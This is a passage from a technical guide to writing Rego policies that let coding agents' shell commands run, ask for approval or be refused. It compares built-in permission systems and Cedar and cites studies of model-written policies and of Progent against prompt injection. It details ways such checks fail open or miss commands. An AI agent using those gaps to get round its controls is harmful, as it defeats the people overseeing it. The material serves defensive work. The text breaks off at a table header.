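The policy in this section takes a parsed command line and returns `allow`, `ask` or `deny`. The parser has already separated program names from arguments, so the rules can compare them directly instead of searching the command text.

### The input document

For `npm test && git push`, the hook sends OPA this input:

```json
{
  "parse": "complete",
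  "commands": [
    {"program": "npm", "args": ["test"], "assignments": {}, "redirections": []},
    {"program": "git", "args": ["push"], "assignments": {}, "redirections": []}
  ],
  "cwd": "/home/user/my-project",
  "branch": "agent/fix-typo"
}
```

The `parse` field is `"complete"` only if the parser accepted the whole line and every word is literal text. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard, a substitution or a construct that the hook doesn't handle, the value is `"partial"`, and the list holds whatever commands the parser could find. If the text doesn't parse at all, the value is `"failed"` and the list is empty.

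`cwd` is the absolute path of the folder where the shell will start, and `branch` is the current git branch. The hook leaves out `branch` if it can't determine the current branch.

A wrapper such as `sudo` gets its own entry, followed by an entry for the command inside it. A deny rule can then match the inner command, while the `sudo` entry prevents automatic approval of the line. The hook drops harmless wrappers such as `timeout`.

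Plural uses Rego to check the tool calls of infrastructure agents on its platform. Its *Workbench policies* recommends recording a few real requests before writing any rules, because similar tools can use different field names.

### The policy

```rego
package agent.shell

project := "/home/user/my-project/"

# Programs that may run with any arguments
any_args := {"echo", "ls", "pwd"}

# Programs that may run with exactly these arguments
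exact_args := {
    "git": {["status"], ["log", "--oneline"]},
    "npm": {["test"], ["run", "build"]},
}

# 1. Ask unless another rule decides
default verdict := "ask"

# 2. Deny if any simple command is forbidden
verdict := "deny" if count(deny) > 0

# 3. Allow if the parse is complete and every command is permitted
verdict := "allow" if {
    count(deny) == 0
    input.parse == "complete"
    startswith($"{input.cwd}/", project)
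    count(input.commands) > 0
    every cmd in input.commands {
        permitted(cmd)
    }
}

# Prohibitions
deny contains "Only the release pipeline publishes packages" if {
    some cmd in input.commands
    cmd.program == "npm"
    "publish" in cmd.args
}

deny contains "Force-pushing can erase other people's commits" if {
    some cmd in input.commands
    cmd.program == "git"
    "push" in cmd.args
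    forced(cmd)
}

deny contains "Commit to a branch of your own, not to main" if {
    some cmd in input.commands
    cmd.program == "git"
    "commit" in cmd.args
    input.branch == "main"
}

forced(cmd) if {
    some arg in cmd.args
    arg in {"--force", "-f"}
}

# In git, a plus sign before a branch name also forces the push
forced(cmd) if {
    some arg in cmd.args
    startswith(arg, "+")
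}

# Permissions
permitted(cmd) if {
    plain(cmd)
    cmd.program in any_args
}

permitted(cmd) if {
    plain(cmd)
    cmd.args in exact_args[cmd.program]
}

permitted(cmd) if {
    plain(cmd)
    cmd.program == "git"
    count(cmd.args) == 3
    cmd.args[0] == "commit"
    cmd.args[1] == "-m"
    startswith(input.branch, "agent/")
}

plain(cmd) if {
    count(cmd.assignments) == 0
    count(cmd.redirections) == 0
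}
```

The prohibitions are deliberately broad. Git accepts options before the word `push`, so the force-push rule matches `push` anywhere among the arguments. It also blocks a few harmless commands as a result, such as `git branch -f push`, which moves a branch named "push".

The permissions are much stricter. `exact_args` compares the complete list of arguments, so `git status` passes but `git status --short` requires approval. Extra spaces and quotes make no difference, because the parser has already removed them. `plain` rejects any command with an assignment or a redirection, so `echo` can print text but can't write it to a file without approval.

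Because the default is `ask`, a command that a deny rule misses usually goes to the user for approval. For example, the policy has no rule for `--force-with-lease`, a safer force-push that stops if someone else has changed the branch in the meantime. No rule permits `git push` either, so the user decides. The same happens with any spelling of a force-push that the policy's author overlooked. Adding `git` to `any_args` would remove this protection.

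Plural instead passes unmatched calls to the platform's normal approval process. A Claude Code hook can do the same by returning no decision when the verdict is `ask`, which leaves the call to Claude Code's own rules.

#### The rule that depends on the branch

`git commit` always adds to the current branch, so its verdict depends on a fact that the command text doesn't contain:

| Current branch | Verdict on `git commit -m "Fix typo"` |
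|---|---|
| `main` | deny |
| `agent/fix-typo` | allow |
| `experiment` | ask |
| missing from the input | ask |

The last row follows from how Rego treats undefined values. If `branch` is missing, neither the deny rule nor the permission applies, so the default remains.

The hook reads the current branch before the line runs, so it misses a branch change made by an earlier command on the same line. In `git switch main && git commit -m "Fix typo"`, the input still contains the old branch, so the deny rule doesn't fire. The verdict is `ask` because no rule permits `git switch`. The policy also doesn't permit `cd`, because it could take the agent into another repository with a different branch.

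### "Any" for deny, "every" for allow

One forbidden command is enough to refuse a line, but approval requires that all its commands are permitted. The deny rules therefore use `some`, and the allow rule uses `every`. Confusing them gives wrong verdicts in both directions:

| Mistake | Line | Correct verdict | Verdict with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| `some` in the allow rule | `npm test && git push` | ask | allow |
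| `every` in the force-push rule | `cd docs && git push --force` | deny | ask |

Policies sometimes express "every" in other ways. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* includes one form with the comment "don't do this!". It collects the result for each element in a set and checks that the set contains only `true`. Applied here, it would look like this:

```rego
{r | some cmd in input.commands; r := permitted(cmd)} == {true}
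```

Open Policy Agent objects to this because it is hard to read, but it is also unsafe in a permission check, because one permitted command would be enough to approve the whole line. For an unlisted command, `permitted(cmd)` is undefined rather than `false`, so it adds nothing to the set. If `git push` is unlisted, the set for `npm test && git push` contains only the `true` from `npm test`, and the condition holds.

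Open Policy Agent's *Policy Reference* has a version that counts the matching elements and compares that number with the size of the collection. It is written for sets, which drop duplicates. If a list contains just `npm test` twice, the set of permitted commands has one member but the list has two, so the condition fails. The only consequence of this mistake is an unnecessary question.

Rego doesn't accept `not every`. To find the commands that caused a question, an author can combine `some` with `not`:

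```rego
unlisted contains cmd.program if {
    some cmd in input.commands
    not permitted(cmd)
}
```

The hook can show this set to the user, so that the question about `npm test && git push` mentions only `git`. Replacing the `every` block with `count(unlisted) == 0` would be less safe. If a bug in the hook left an entry without a `program` field, `cmd.program` would be undefined and the entry would never reach the set, so the count could still be zero. The `every` block fails in this case, as it should.

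### The empty list

`every` is true for an empty list. That was harmless for a meeting with no guests, but if the parser returns an empty list for text it can't parse, this policy could approve that text.

If the allow rule contained only `count(deny) == 0` and the `every` block, the verdict for text that doesn't parse would be `allow`. The list of commands would be empty, so no deny rule would match, and `every` would be true because there would be no commands to check. The hook would then send the unchecked line to the shell.

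Either `input.parse == "complete"` or `count(input.commands) > 0` would prevent this. The parse check also stops lines that the parser only partly parsed. The count check protects against a hook that catches an error, returns an empty list and still reports a complete parse, but it also fails on lines that contain only a comment, so the user gets a needless question about them.

Neither check helps if the hook drops one of two commands and reports success. The list then looks normal, and only comparing it with what the shell runs would reveal the fault.

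Deny rules can work on a partial parse. If the parser finds a force-push next to something it can't interpret, the policy can still deny the whole command line.

### Six commands by hand

In all six cases, the agent is in the project folder on the branch `agent/fix-typo`.

| Command text | Simple commands in the input | Forbidden | Permitted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git status` | `git` | none | all | allow |
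| `npm run build && npm test` | `npm`, `npm` | none | all | allow |
| `npm test && git push` | `npm`, `git` | none | only `npm` | ask |
| `cd docs && git push --force` | `cd`, `git` | `git` | none | deny |
| `echo "git push --force"` | `echo` | none | all | allow |
| `echo "unfinished` | none; the parse failed | none | nothing to check | ask |

For the force-push, OPA first sets `cmd` to the `cd` entry, which fails the comparison with `git`. The second entry matches the rule because its program is `git`, its arguments include `push`, and `forced` finds `--force`. OPA adds the message to the `deny` set, so `count(deny)` is 1.

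In the `echo` command, the same words are a single argument to `echo`, so the condition `cmd.program == "git"` is false and the rule does not match. A text search for those words would have refused the command.

With the input saved in a file, OPA can evaluate any of these cases from the command line:

```sh
opa eval --data policy.rego --input input.json --format raw \
  'data.agent.shell.verdict'
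```

### A flat list or the whole tree

The hook could send OPA the parser's tree and leave Rego to find the commands with `walk`, which pairs each value in the tree with its path:

```rego
deny contains "Force-pushing can erase other people's commits" if {
    walk(input.tree, [_, node])
    node.type == "command"
    node.program == "git"
    "push" in node.args
    forced(node)
}
```

This finds a force-push at any depth, even inside a loop within a substitution. A rule that listed the path to each place a command might appear would miss any place its author forgot. For this reason, Tessl, which publishes instructions for coding agents, tests whether agents use `walk` when they write rules for nested Terraform plans.

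The example assumes a simpler tree than most parsers produce. In a raw tree, the program name and each argument are usually separate nodes, and quoted arguments still have their quotes. Rego rules written for a raw tree would have to reassemble each command before checking it, and a team that changed its parser would have to rewrite them.

Allow rules are harder to write over a tree than over a flat list. `walk` visits nodes of every type, but a rule that selects the `command` nodes ignores the rest, including types that a new version of the grammar adds. The policy would need another rule to check that every node has a known type. With a flat list, the hook does that check once and reports the result in `parse`.

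Trees also make tests longer. OPA tests can replace most functions with simple stand-ins, but not `walk`, so each test needs a realistic tree.

A flat list is the better choice for most policies, provided that the code that builds it has thorough tests. The hook can add whichever connections between commands the rules need. If each entry has a `stage` field giving its position in a pipeline, a rule can refuse to feed another program's output into a shell:

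```rego
deny contains "Save the script and review it before running it" if {
    some cmd in input.commands
    cmd.program in {"sh", "bash"}
    cmd.stage > 1
}
```

### Unit tests

The command `opa test` runs every rule whose name begins with `test_`. One such rule can go through a whole table of cases:

```rego
package agent.shell_test

import data.agent.shell

command(program, args) := {
    "program": program,
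    "args": args,
    "assignments": {},
    "redirections": [],
}

cases := {
    "permitted pair": {
        "parse": "complete",
        "commands": [command("npm", ["run", "build"]), command("npm", ["test"])],
        "want": "allow",
    },
    "permitted and unlisted": {
        "parse": "complete",
        "commands": [command("npm", ["test"]), command("git", ["push"])],
        "want": "ask",
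    },
    "force-push after cd": {
        "parse": "complete",
        "commands": [command("cd", ["docs"]), command("git", ["push", "--force"])],
        "want": "deny",
    },
    "partly parsed": {
        "parse": "partial",
        "commands": [command("echo", ["hello"])],
        "want": "ask",
    },
    "no commands": {
        "parse": "complete",
        "commands": [],
        "want": "ask",
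    },
}

test_verdict[name] if {
    some name, tc in cases
    request := {
        "parse": tc.parse,
        "commands": tc.commands,
        "cwd": "/home/user/my-project",
        "branch": "agent/fix-typo",
    }
    shell.verdict == tc.want with input as request
}
```

The keyword `with` replaces the input for one expression. OPA reports each case by name, so a failure points to a particular command.

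A good way to check the tests is to break the policy on purpose. Without `input.parse == "complete"`, the case "partly parsed" fails, and without `count(input.commands) > 0`, "no commands" fails. But deleting `count(deny) == 0` from the allow rule makes no difference, because no command is currently both forbidden and permitted. The line is there for later changes. If someone adds `cd` and `git` to `any_args`, a force-push will match both verdicts, and without that line OPA will return an error. A test can make this change temporarily, because `with` can also replace values inside the policy:

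```rego
test_deny_wins if {
    shell.verdict == "deny" with input.commands as [command("git", ["push", "-f"])]
        with input.parse as "complete"
        with input.cwd as "/home/user/my-project"
        with shell.any_args as {"git"}
}
```

Tests that expect `ask` can pass for the wrong reason. If `commands` is misspelled in the test input, the policy finds no commands and returns its default, which is also `ask`. Each `ask` case should therefore have a close counterpart that expects `allow`, as in the first two cases above.

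The test command has a similar weakness. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing*, `opa test` reports success when it finds no tests, for instance because of a misspelt name. Adding `--fail-on-empty` makes this a failure. With `--coverage`, OPA lists the lines that the tests never evaluated, and an uncovered rule head means that the rule's conditions never held. Coverage is measured only by line, so if a line lists both `--force` and `-f`, a test that uses only `--force` still marks it as covered.

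These tests start from parsed commands, so they can't detect parsing mistakes. A team also needs tests that send command text through the whole hook. pi-opa-net's tests of this kind run its command-line program with a real copy of OPA and cover at least 40 percent of its 42 rules.

### Checking field names against a schema

A schema catches misspelt field names before any test runs. For this policy it could be:

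```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "parse": {"type": "string"},
    "cwd": {"type": "string"},
    "branch": {"type": "string"},
    "commands": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "program": {"type": "string"},
          "args": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
          "assignments": {"type": "object"},
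          "redirections": {"type": "array"}
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

This command checks the policy against it:

```sh
opa check --strict --schema input-schema.json policy.rego
```

A schema check would catch a misspelling such as `input.comands`. The `--strict` option adds errors for unused variables and imports, which sometimes result from misspellings. A team can also write the schema into the policy file as a specially formatted comment. OPA then applies it in every check and test, even without the `--schema` option.

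Schema checking misses several kinds of mistake. OPA ignores the JSON Schema keyword `enum`, which lists a field's permitted values, so it can't detect a rule that compares `input.parse` with an unlisted value such as `"completed"`. It also can't check the contents of a field that the schema describes only in general terms. Open Policy Agent's *Enhanced Type Checking for OPA with JSON Schema Annotations* gives the example of a Kubernetes schema that defines one field simply as an object, so OPA misses any misspelled names inside that field.

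OPA can miss similar errors inside functions, because it treats their arguments as values of unknown type. Writing `cmd.arg` instead of `cmd.args` inside `permitted` leads to an extra question, but the same mistake inside `forced` would disable the rule against force-pushing, so the helper functions of deny rules need tests most.

The schema also doesn't warn about fields that may be absent. The validator for Cedar, another policy language, rejects a rule that reads an optional field without first checking that it exists. *RegoMender* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a Rego rule that is supposed to refuse Kubernetes objects that lack certain labels, but doesn't fire if an object has no `labels` field at all. The corrected rule reads the field with `object.get`, which returns an empty object when the field is missing.

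### Rego written by language models

A team could ask a language model to write a policy like this one, but in 2025 models often failed to produce valid Rego. *ARPaCCino* (2025) reports that GPT-4o produced none in five attempts, even with documentation to consult, while Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded every time. Large models now mostly get the syntax right, but the rules they write may still not express what people meant.

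In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write access policies for 100 software projects that use Rego. The models could read each project's code, comments and documentation, but not its existing policy. OPA accepted 89 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's policies and 93 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's at the first attempt. After the models saw the error messages and tried again, OPA accepted 100 and 99 percent, respectively.

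To check the decisions, two other models used the same material to write test requests and expected answers. The policies gave the expected answer for 76 to 80 percent of the requests. Human reviewers accepted only 91.5 percent of a sample of the Rego cases, so some of the tests were wrong. But even if every faulty test had caused a disagreement, the policies would have been wrong for roughly one request in nine to one in seven.

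Agreement was much higher, above 98 percent, in OpenFGA, a language for permissions based on relationships such as ownership. Mostofa and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of conditions behind each decision. Most OpenFGA tests depended on one condition or none, while more than a third of the Rego tests depended on six or more. Short rules with few conditions should therefore be easier for a model to get right.

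Even among Rego policies that developers had published, 52.7 percent failed `opa check` in the same study. A policy that fails this check may still work in use, because some policies rely on functions that only their host program provides, and others may predate the syntax changes in version 1.0.

The errors that matter most for a permission check are those in policies that compile. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, gave Claude 372 access requirements in plain English. It produced a fully correct policy for 15.3 percent of them with a single prompt, and for 50.3 percent with a pipeline that first identified the subject, action, resource and conditions, and then checked and tested the code.

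Most of that gap comes from requirements for which the single prompt produced no policy. On the 77 requirements for which both methods produced one, the rates were 74 and 91 percent. The correct answers also had to pass tests generated from the pipeline's interpretation of the requirement, so an error in that interpretation could appear in both the policy and its test.

Of eight requirements to forbid something, the single prompt produced a working deny rule for three and the pipeline for seven. In the failed cases, the model often wrote only `default allow := false`. That can be enough if a system refuses everything that no rule allows. But in a policy with three verdicts, a missing deny rule means the system asks for approval of a command it should refuse, and a broad allow rule could let the command run without asking.

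Models also dropped conditions, such as when they turned a requirement about "the assigned nurse" into a rule for all nurses. With the single prompt, they left out the ownership condition in three of five policies that needed one, compared with none in the pipeline. These samples are tiny, but the same error in agent permissions could turn "the agent may commit to its own branches" into permission to commit to any branch.

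Repair is easier to automate than interpretation, because OPA's error messages can identify what is wrong. Mostofa and colleagues tested a model on 25 invalid Rego policies. It fixed 23 when given the error message for each policy, but none when given three valid policies from similar projects instead.

Rego defects that fail tests are harder to repair than syntax errors. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,159 Rego defects from public projects, each with the developer's correction. In 60 percent of them, fixing the first error exposed another of a different kind. Another 196 defects passed `opa check` but failed a test. Using DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Code repaired 64 percent of the defects, Codex repaired 60 percent, and a system of three cooperating agents built for Rego repaired 78 percent. The three-agent system reached 82 percent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Stronger models have come out since,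 so current agents probably do better.

The collection can't show how common silent errors are because it includes only defects that failed `opa check` or a test. It would have left out a deny rule with a misspelt field and no test.

A model can reasonably draft the rules for a command policy, but a person should write the expected verdicts first. If the same model writes both, it may make the same mistake in both. Writing the verdicts doesn't require knowing Rego, so anyone on the team can say whether `npm test && git push` should run without approval.

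## How does Rego compare with the rule systems built into coding agents?

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each have their own rule language, so many developers never need Rego. All three can allow a command, ask about it or refuse it, but they resolve conflicts between rules differently. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow. Codex applies the strictest rule that matches. Gemini CLI gives every rule a priority number and applies the matching rule with the highest number.

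### One requirement in four languages

Suppose a team wants the agent to run `git log` freely, ask before any push, and never force-push. For brevity, the examples cover only the `--force` option, not other ways to force a push.

In Claude Code, the rules go in a JSON settings file:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(git log *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": [
      "Bash(git push --force *)",
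      "Bash(git push * --force)",
      "Bash(git push * --force *)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The three deny patterns cover the option straight after `push`, at the end and in the middle. The last two can't be merged, because a final ` *` matches a command with nothing after it only if it is the pattern's only wildcard. A single pattern, `git push *--force*`, would cover every position but also block the safer `--force-with-lease`.

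Codex's rules are in Starlark, a restricted dialect of Python:

```python
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "log"], decision = "allow")
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "push"], decision = "prompt")
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push", "--force"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "This can erase other people's commits.",
    match = ["git push --force origin main"],
    not_match = ["git push --force-with-lease origin main"],
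)
```

A pattern is a list of words that must match the beginning of the command, so the last rule applies only when `--force` comes straight after `push`. If the option comes later, the `prompt` rule still matches and Codex prompts the user. The practitioner's guide *Codex CLI Execution Policy Rules* (2026) notes that patterns can't contain wildcards or regular expressions. However, a position can hold a list of alternatives. For example, one of OpenAI's own rules in *Running Codex safely* allows `kubectl`, the command-line tool for Kubernetes, with any of three read-only subcommands.

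Gemini CLI reads rules from TOML, a simple configuration format:

```toml
[[rule]]
toolName = "run_shell_command"
commandPrefix = "git log"
decision = "allow"
priority = 100

[[rule]]
toolName = "run_shell_command"
commandPrefix = "git push"
decision = "ask_user"
priority = 200

[[rule]]
toolName = "run_shell_command"
commandRegex = 'git push (.* )?--force[ "]'
decision = "deny"
priority = 300
denyMessage = "This can erase other people's commits."
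```

The regular expression includes a quotation mark because Gemini CLI tests it against the tool call's arguments as JSON, where a quotation mark ends the command. If the JSON also includes a description of the command, the pattern could match `--force` in the description, causing Gemini CLI to refuse an ordinary push.

The Rego version uses the input document from the previous section:

```rego
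package agent.git

default verdict := "ask"

verdict := "deny" if force_push

verdict := "allow" if {
    not force_push
    input.parse == "complete"
    count(input.commands) > 0
    every cmd in input.commands {
        cmd.program == "git"
        cmd.args[0] == "log"
        count(cmd.assignments) == 0
        count(cmd.redirections) == 0
    }
}

force_push if {
    some cmd in input.commands
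    cmd.program == "git"
    "push" in cmd.args
    "--force" in cmd.args
}
```

This is the longest of the four, and it also needs a hook and a parser, which the agents already include. In return, it finds the option wherever it appears:

| Command | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `--force` straight after `push` | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| `--force` later in the command | deny | ask | deny | deny |
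| `--force-with-lease` | ask | ask | ask | ask |
| `--force`, with another git option before `push` | no rule matches | no rule matches | no rule matches | deny |

When no rule matches a push, Claude Code and Gemini CLI normally ask the user before running it, and Codex doesn't automatically let it run outside the sandbox. The last row matters more if the user has turned prompts off or broadly allowed git commands.

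### Context, exceptions and tests

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions about context | mostly through hooks | none | approval mode, subagent, whether a user is present | any fact in the input or data |
| Exceptions to a denial | only in file rules | none | a rule with higher priority | a condition in the rule |
| Checks on the rules | startup warnings | examples in each rule, and a test command | not built into the rules | unit tests and schemas |

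None of the three built-in languages has a condition for the current git branch, so none can express the rule from the previous section that lets the agent commit only to its own branches. Starlark has functions and conditions, but Codex runs the rule file at startup, before there is a command to examine.

Gemini CLI comes closest to Rego here. According to Google's *Policy engine*, a rule can be limited to one subagent, to certain approval modes, or to times when no user is present. If a user permanently approves a tool in the default mode, the approval carries over to more permissive modes but not to the read-only planning mode.

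Exceptions are where the conflict rules matter most. Suppose the team wants to permit force-pushes from the agent's own branches if a person approves. In Rego, the author adds one line to `force_push`:

```rego
not startswith(input.branch, "agent/")
```

The verdict for those branches changes from `deny` to `ask`. If the branch is missing from the input, the `not` holds and OPA still refuses the command. (`ask` is as far as this exception should go, because a push can name a branch other than the current one.)

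In Claude Code and Codex, users can't make an exception to a command denial by adding another rule, so they have to narrow the denial itself. Claude Code's file rules do allow exceptions. A pattern beginning with `!` can exempt `sample.env` from a rule that blocks all `.env` files. Kiro, another coding agent, has an `exclude` field for exceptions. An example in Kiro's *Permissions* allows all npm commands except those that begin with `npm publish`. The field only limits the rule it belongs to, so it can't cancel a denial in another rule.

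In Gemini CLI, any rule can override a weaker one, including a denial. The engine adds a rule's priority, divided by 1,000, to a base number for its source:

| Source of the rule | Base | Final priority of a rule numbered 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in defaults | 1 | 1.300 |
| Extension | 2 | 2.300 |
| User | 4 | 4.300 |
| Administrator | 5 | 5.300 |

(Base 3 belongs to project rules, which currently have no effect.) An administrator's `allow` therefore overrides a developer's own `deny`. In Claude Code, by contrast, a tool denied at any level stays denied, and Codex administrators can only add rules that prompt or forbid.

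Of the built-in systems, Codex has the most convenient tests. The `match` and `not_match` examples are part of the rule, and Codex reports an error at startup if one is wrong. These examples test only whether that rule matches. To test the rules together, `codex execpolicy check` takes a command and prints the strictest decision, along with every rule that matched. Gemini CLI's quick start suggests the riskier test of writing a rule against recursive deletion and then asking the agent to delete everything on the machine.

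The built-in rule languages are easier to learn than Rego. A developer can write a correct rule for `npm test` in Claude Code or Gemini CLI within a minute, which is unlikely on a first day with Rego. But mistakes can go unnoticed in these languages, as they can in Rego. Claude Code accepts a rule such as `Write(docs/**)` but never matches it against a file, because it checks all edits against `Edit` rules. In Gemini CLI, an underscore in the name of an external tool server can stop a rule from working without causing an error.

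### Distribution and decision records

Administrators can set rules centrally in all three agents. Claude Code has managed settings, with an option that disables permission rules from all other settings sources. Gemini CLI reads administrators' rules from a system folder. Codex accepts administrators' rules from OpenAI's cloud service, device-management software or a file on the machine.

Some of these channels fail open. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex keeps a signed copy of the cloud rules, but if it has no valid copy and can't download one, it continues without them. Gemini CLI ignores the rules in its system folder if the folder has the wrong owner or ordinary users can write to it. This keeps users from planting rules there, but a mistake in the folder's permissions also switches off the company's policy. A company that uses Codex can put its most important prohibitions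 in the file on each machine, which doesn't depend on the network.

OpenAI's sample configuration also has a rule that requires approval for any command starting with `bash`, `sh` or `zsh`. This rule should catch scripts that Codex can't split, since rules for individual programs would miss them.

OPA's server can download its rules from a central web server and send back a record of each decision. If every agent's hook queries OPA, an auditor can search one set of records for every refused push. Codex can export telemetry to a destination that administrators choose, but a company with several agents would have to combine several log formats.

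### What Cedar can prove

Unit tests check only the commands somebody thought of. Amazon designed Cedar, an open-source policy language, so that a program can check a property for every possible request. Cedar policies either permit or forbid an action. A request that no policy permits is refused, and `forbid` always overrides `permit`. Since Cedar has no `ask`, a hook can query it twice, first about running the command and then about running it with approval:

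```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"run", resource)
when { context.program == "git" && context.subcommand == "log" };

permit (principal, action == Action::"run_if_approved", resource);

forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
    context.program == "git" &&
    context.subcommand == "push" &&
    context.args.contains("--force")
};
```

If Cedar permits `run`, the verdict is `allow`. If it permits only `run_if_approved`, the verdict is `ask`, and otherwise it is `deny`.

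*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check whether rewriting a policy to make it shorter has changed any verdict. A compiler translates both versions into a logical formula that is true for any request that one version permits and the other refuses. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then either finds such a request or proves that none exists.

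The example is a to-do list app. One policy lets everyone create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating any. A developer merges the two by adding a condition to the first policy that excludes interns. The solver returns a specific intern who could previously see his own lists and now can't. Restricting the condition to list creation solves the problem. Checks like this took an average of 75.1 milliseconds.

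Cedar's translation is sound, complete and decidable. This means that if the solver finds no difference, there is none, that every difference it finds is real, and that it can always compute an answer. Cedar achieves this by omitting features such as general loops. Rego has nested searches and many built-in functions, including one that makes web requests, so no comparable translation covers the whole language. Someone could encode a small Rego policy for a solver by hand, but would then have to show that the encoding was faithful to the policy.

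Some guarantees can be proved without a solver. In Codex, for example, adding a `forbidden` rule can never allow a command that was previously refused, because the strictest rule wins. The same is true of command denials in Claude Code and `forbid` in Cedar. By contrast, a new rule in Gemini CLI can override an old denial, and a new definition of a helper rule in Rego can change verdicts anywhere in the policy.

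Cedar's restrictions limit how it can check shell commands. In the grammar that Cutler and colleagues give, a policy can test whether a set contains `--force`, but it can't apply a condition to each command on a line, as Rego's `every` does. The hook has to query Cedar about each simple command and combine the answers itself, so the proof doesn't cover that step. It doesn't cover the parser either. If the parser leaves `--force` out of the arguments, a force-push could get through despite a proof that Cedar never permits one.

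Cedar also has a counterpart to Rego's undefined values. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a policy if evaluating it causes an error, so a `forbid` policy that causes an error has no effect. Cedar's validator catches most such errors in advance if the team gives it a schema.

Cutler and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, also found that Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three sample applications. The extra speed could help a busy web service but would hardly matter for a coding agent.

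### Progent's changing policies

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose rules each allow or forbid calls to one tool, with conditions on the tool's arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to the user. Progent applies forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. It uses a solver for policies that change while an agent works.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Prompt injection could influence those proposals, so Progent compares the old policy *P* with the new policy *P′* before applying it. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that *P* allows, the solver checks whether

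*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

Progent applies a policy change automatically if every call the new policy allows was already allowed by the old one. Any other change adds a permission and needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the user chose in advance. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow between approvals, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. *When Answering Is Administering* proposes a similar condition for rule changes that arrive with an approval.

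On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. In both tests, Progent automatically approved every request for more permissions, to simulate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore come from the policies that the model wrote, and are weak evidence of how well the approval step works. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5 percent. Only 6 percent of the policy changes in that test needed approval, so asking a person about them would be practical.

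Most tools in these benchmarks take separate, typed arguments, such as the recipient of a message. A shell tool has one argument that matters, the command text. A Progent rule would have to match that text with a regular expression, with the problems described earlier, unless a parser first split the command into fields. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permissions the task needs.

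A team that prefers Rego could use the idea without the solver. For example, it could let an agent or an approval service add entries to a denylist in OPA's data, but require a person to approve removals. Additions can then only tighten the policy, as long as the Rego rules use the list only to refuse commands.

### Translating one policy for several agents

A company with three agents could write its rules once and have a program translate them for each agent, as TanStack, an open-source project with tools for building software on top of agents, does. In TanStack's *Policy*, a developer lists the commands to allow, ask about or deny, and an adapter converts the lists into each agent's own settings. If an agent's settings can't express a rule, the adapter skips that rule with a warning and the run continues.

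The skipped rules may be the important ones. If a policy allows everything by default and only lists commands to deny, Codex and Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, don't enforce the list. TanStack says the surrounding sandbox provides the isolation in that case, and recommends Claude Code to anyone who needs each denial enforced. Codex has its own `forbidden` rules, but TanStack's adapter uses only Codex's approval and sandbox settings, so a translated policy can be weaker than one written directly for the agent.

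dotai, a similar tool, translates permissions for six agents, and its documentation warns that coverage and granularity "vary significantly across tools". Even a careful translator would have trouble with the example above, since Codex has no single pattern for `--force` in any position. An exception that relies on Gemini CLI's priorities has no direct equivalent in Codex or Claude Code.

A translator should stop with an error when it can't express a denial, because developers rarely read warnings in a long log. A team can also run the same harmless test commands through every agent and compare the verdicts.

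With OPA, the rules stay in one language, but each agent still needs an adapter to convert its hook's JSON into the common input format. A mistake in an adapter can disable a rule for that agent only. But the adapter is ordinary code that does one narrow task, and a required-field check in the policy can catch many of its mistakes.

Coding agents are also replaced more often than company policies. On 18 June 2026, Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to individual subscribers and free users, though it remains available with enterprise licences and paid API keys. Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* says the new tool keeps hooks, subagents and extensions but won't have every feature at first, and it doesn't mention the policy engine. In Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, the main control is a choice of four modes, which range from asking before every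 action except reads to never asking. A team switching to Antigravity CLI would have had to rewrite a long TOML policy, whereas Rego rules would mainly have needed a new adapter.

### One developer or a whole company

For one developer with one agent, the built-in rules are usually the better choice. They need no server or hook that could fail, and the vendor maintains the parser. If a rule denies a whole tool, Claude Code and Gemini CLI hide the tool from the model, while a hook can only refuse calls after the model proposes them. Codex's rules also determine whether a command may leave the sandbox, which a hook can't do. A developer who needs one condition about the current branch can write a short hook script and leave everything else to the built-in rules.

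A general policy engine makes more sense for a company with several agents, rules that depend on roles or branches, and auditors who want one record. Olivier (2026), in *Your AI coding agents need guardrails. Not the kind you think*, argues for central policies that neither the developer nor the agent can override. Olivier works at Cerbos, which sells such an engine, and the article overstates the weakness of built-in controls when it describes current safety as asking the agent nicely. That is true of written instructions but not of Claude Code's permission rules. Cerbos's product also depends on Claude Code to call its hook.

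The argument about scale is stronger. An administrator can't review every developer's settings file, and marketing staff who use a coding agent to explore a product shouldn't have to write command rules. Olivier also suggests connecting the engine with no restrictions at first, recording every tool call for a week, and then writing rules for what the agents do. A company can do the same with OPA, as long as the hook returns no decision instead of `allow` during that week.

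## What can static command rules not see?

A command rule returns its verdict before the command runs, using the text and a few added facts such as the current branch. The command's effect also depends on which programs the machine has, what their options do, what their files contain and how the shell interprets the line. No rule language can test a fact that isn't in its input, so Rego and the built-in systems have the same gaps:

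| Gap | Why a rule misses it | Does a better parser help? |
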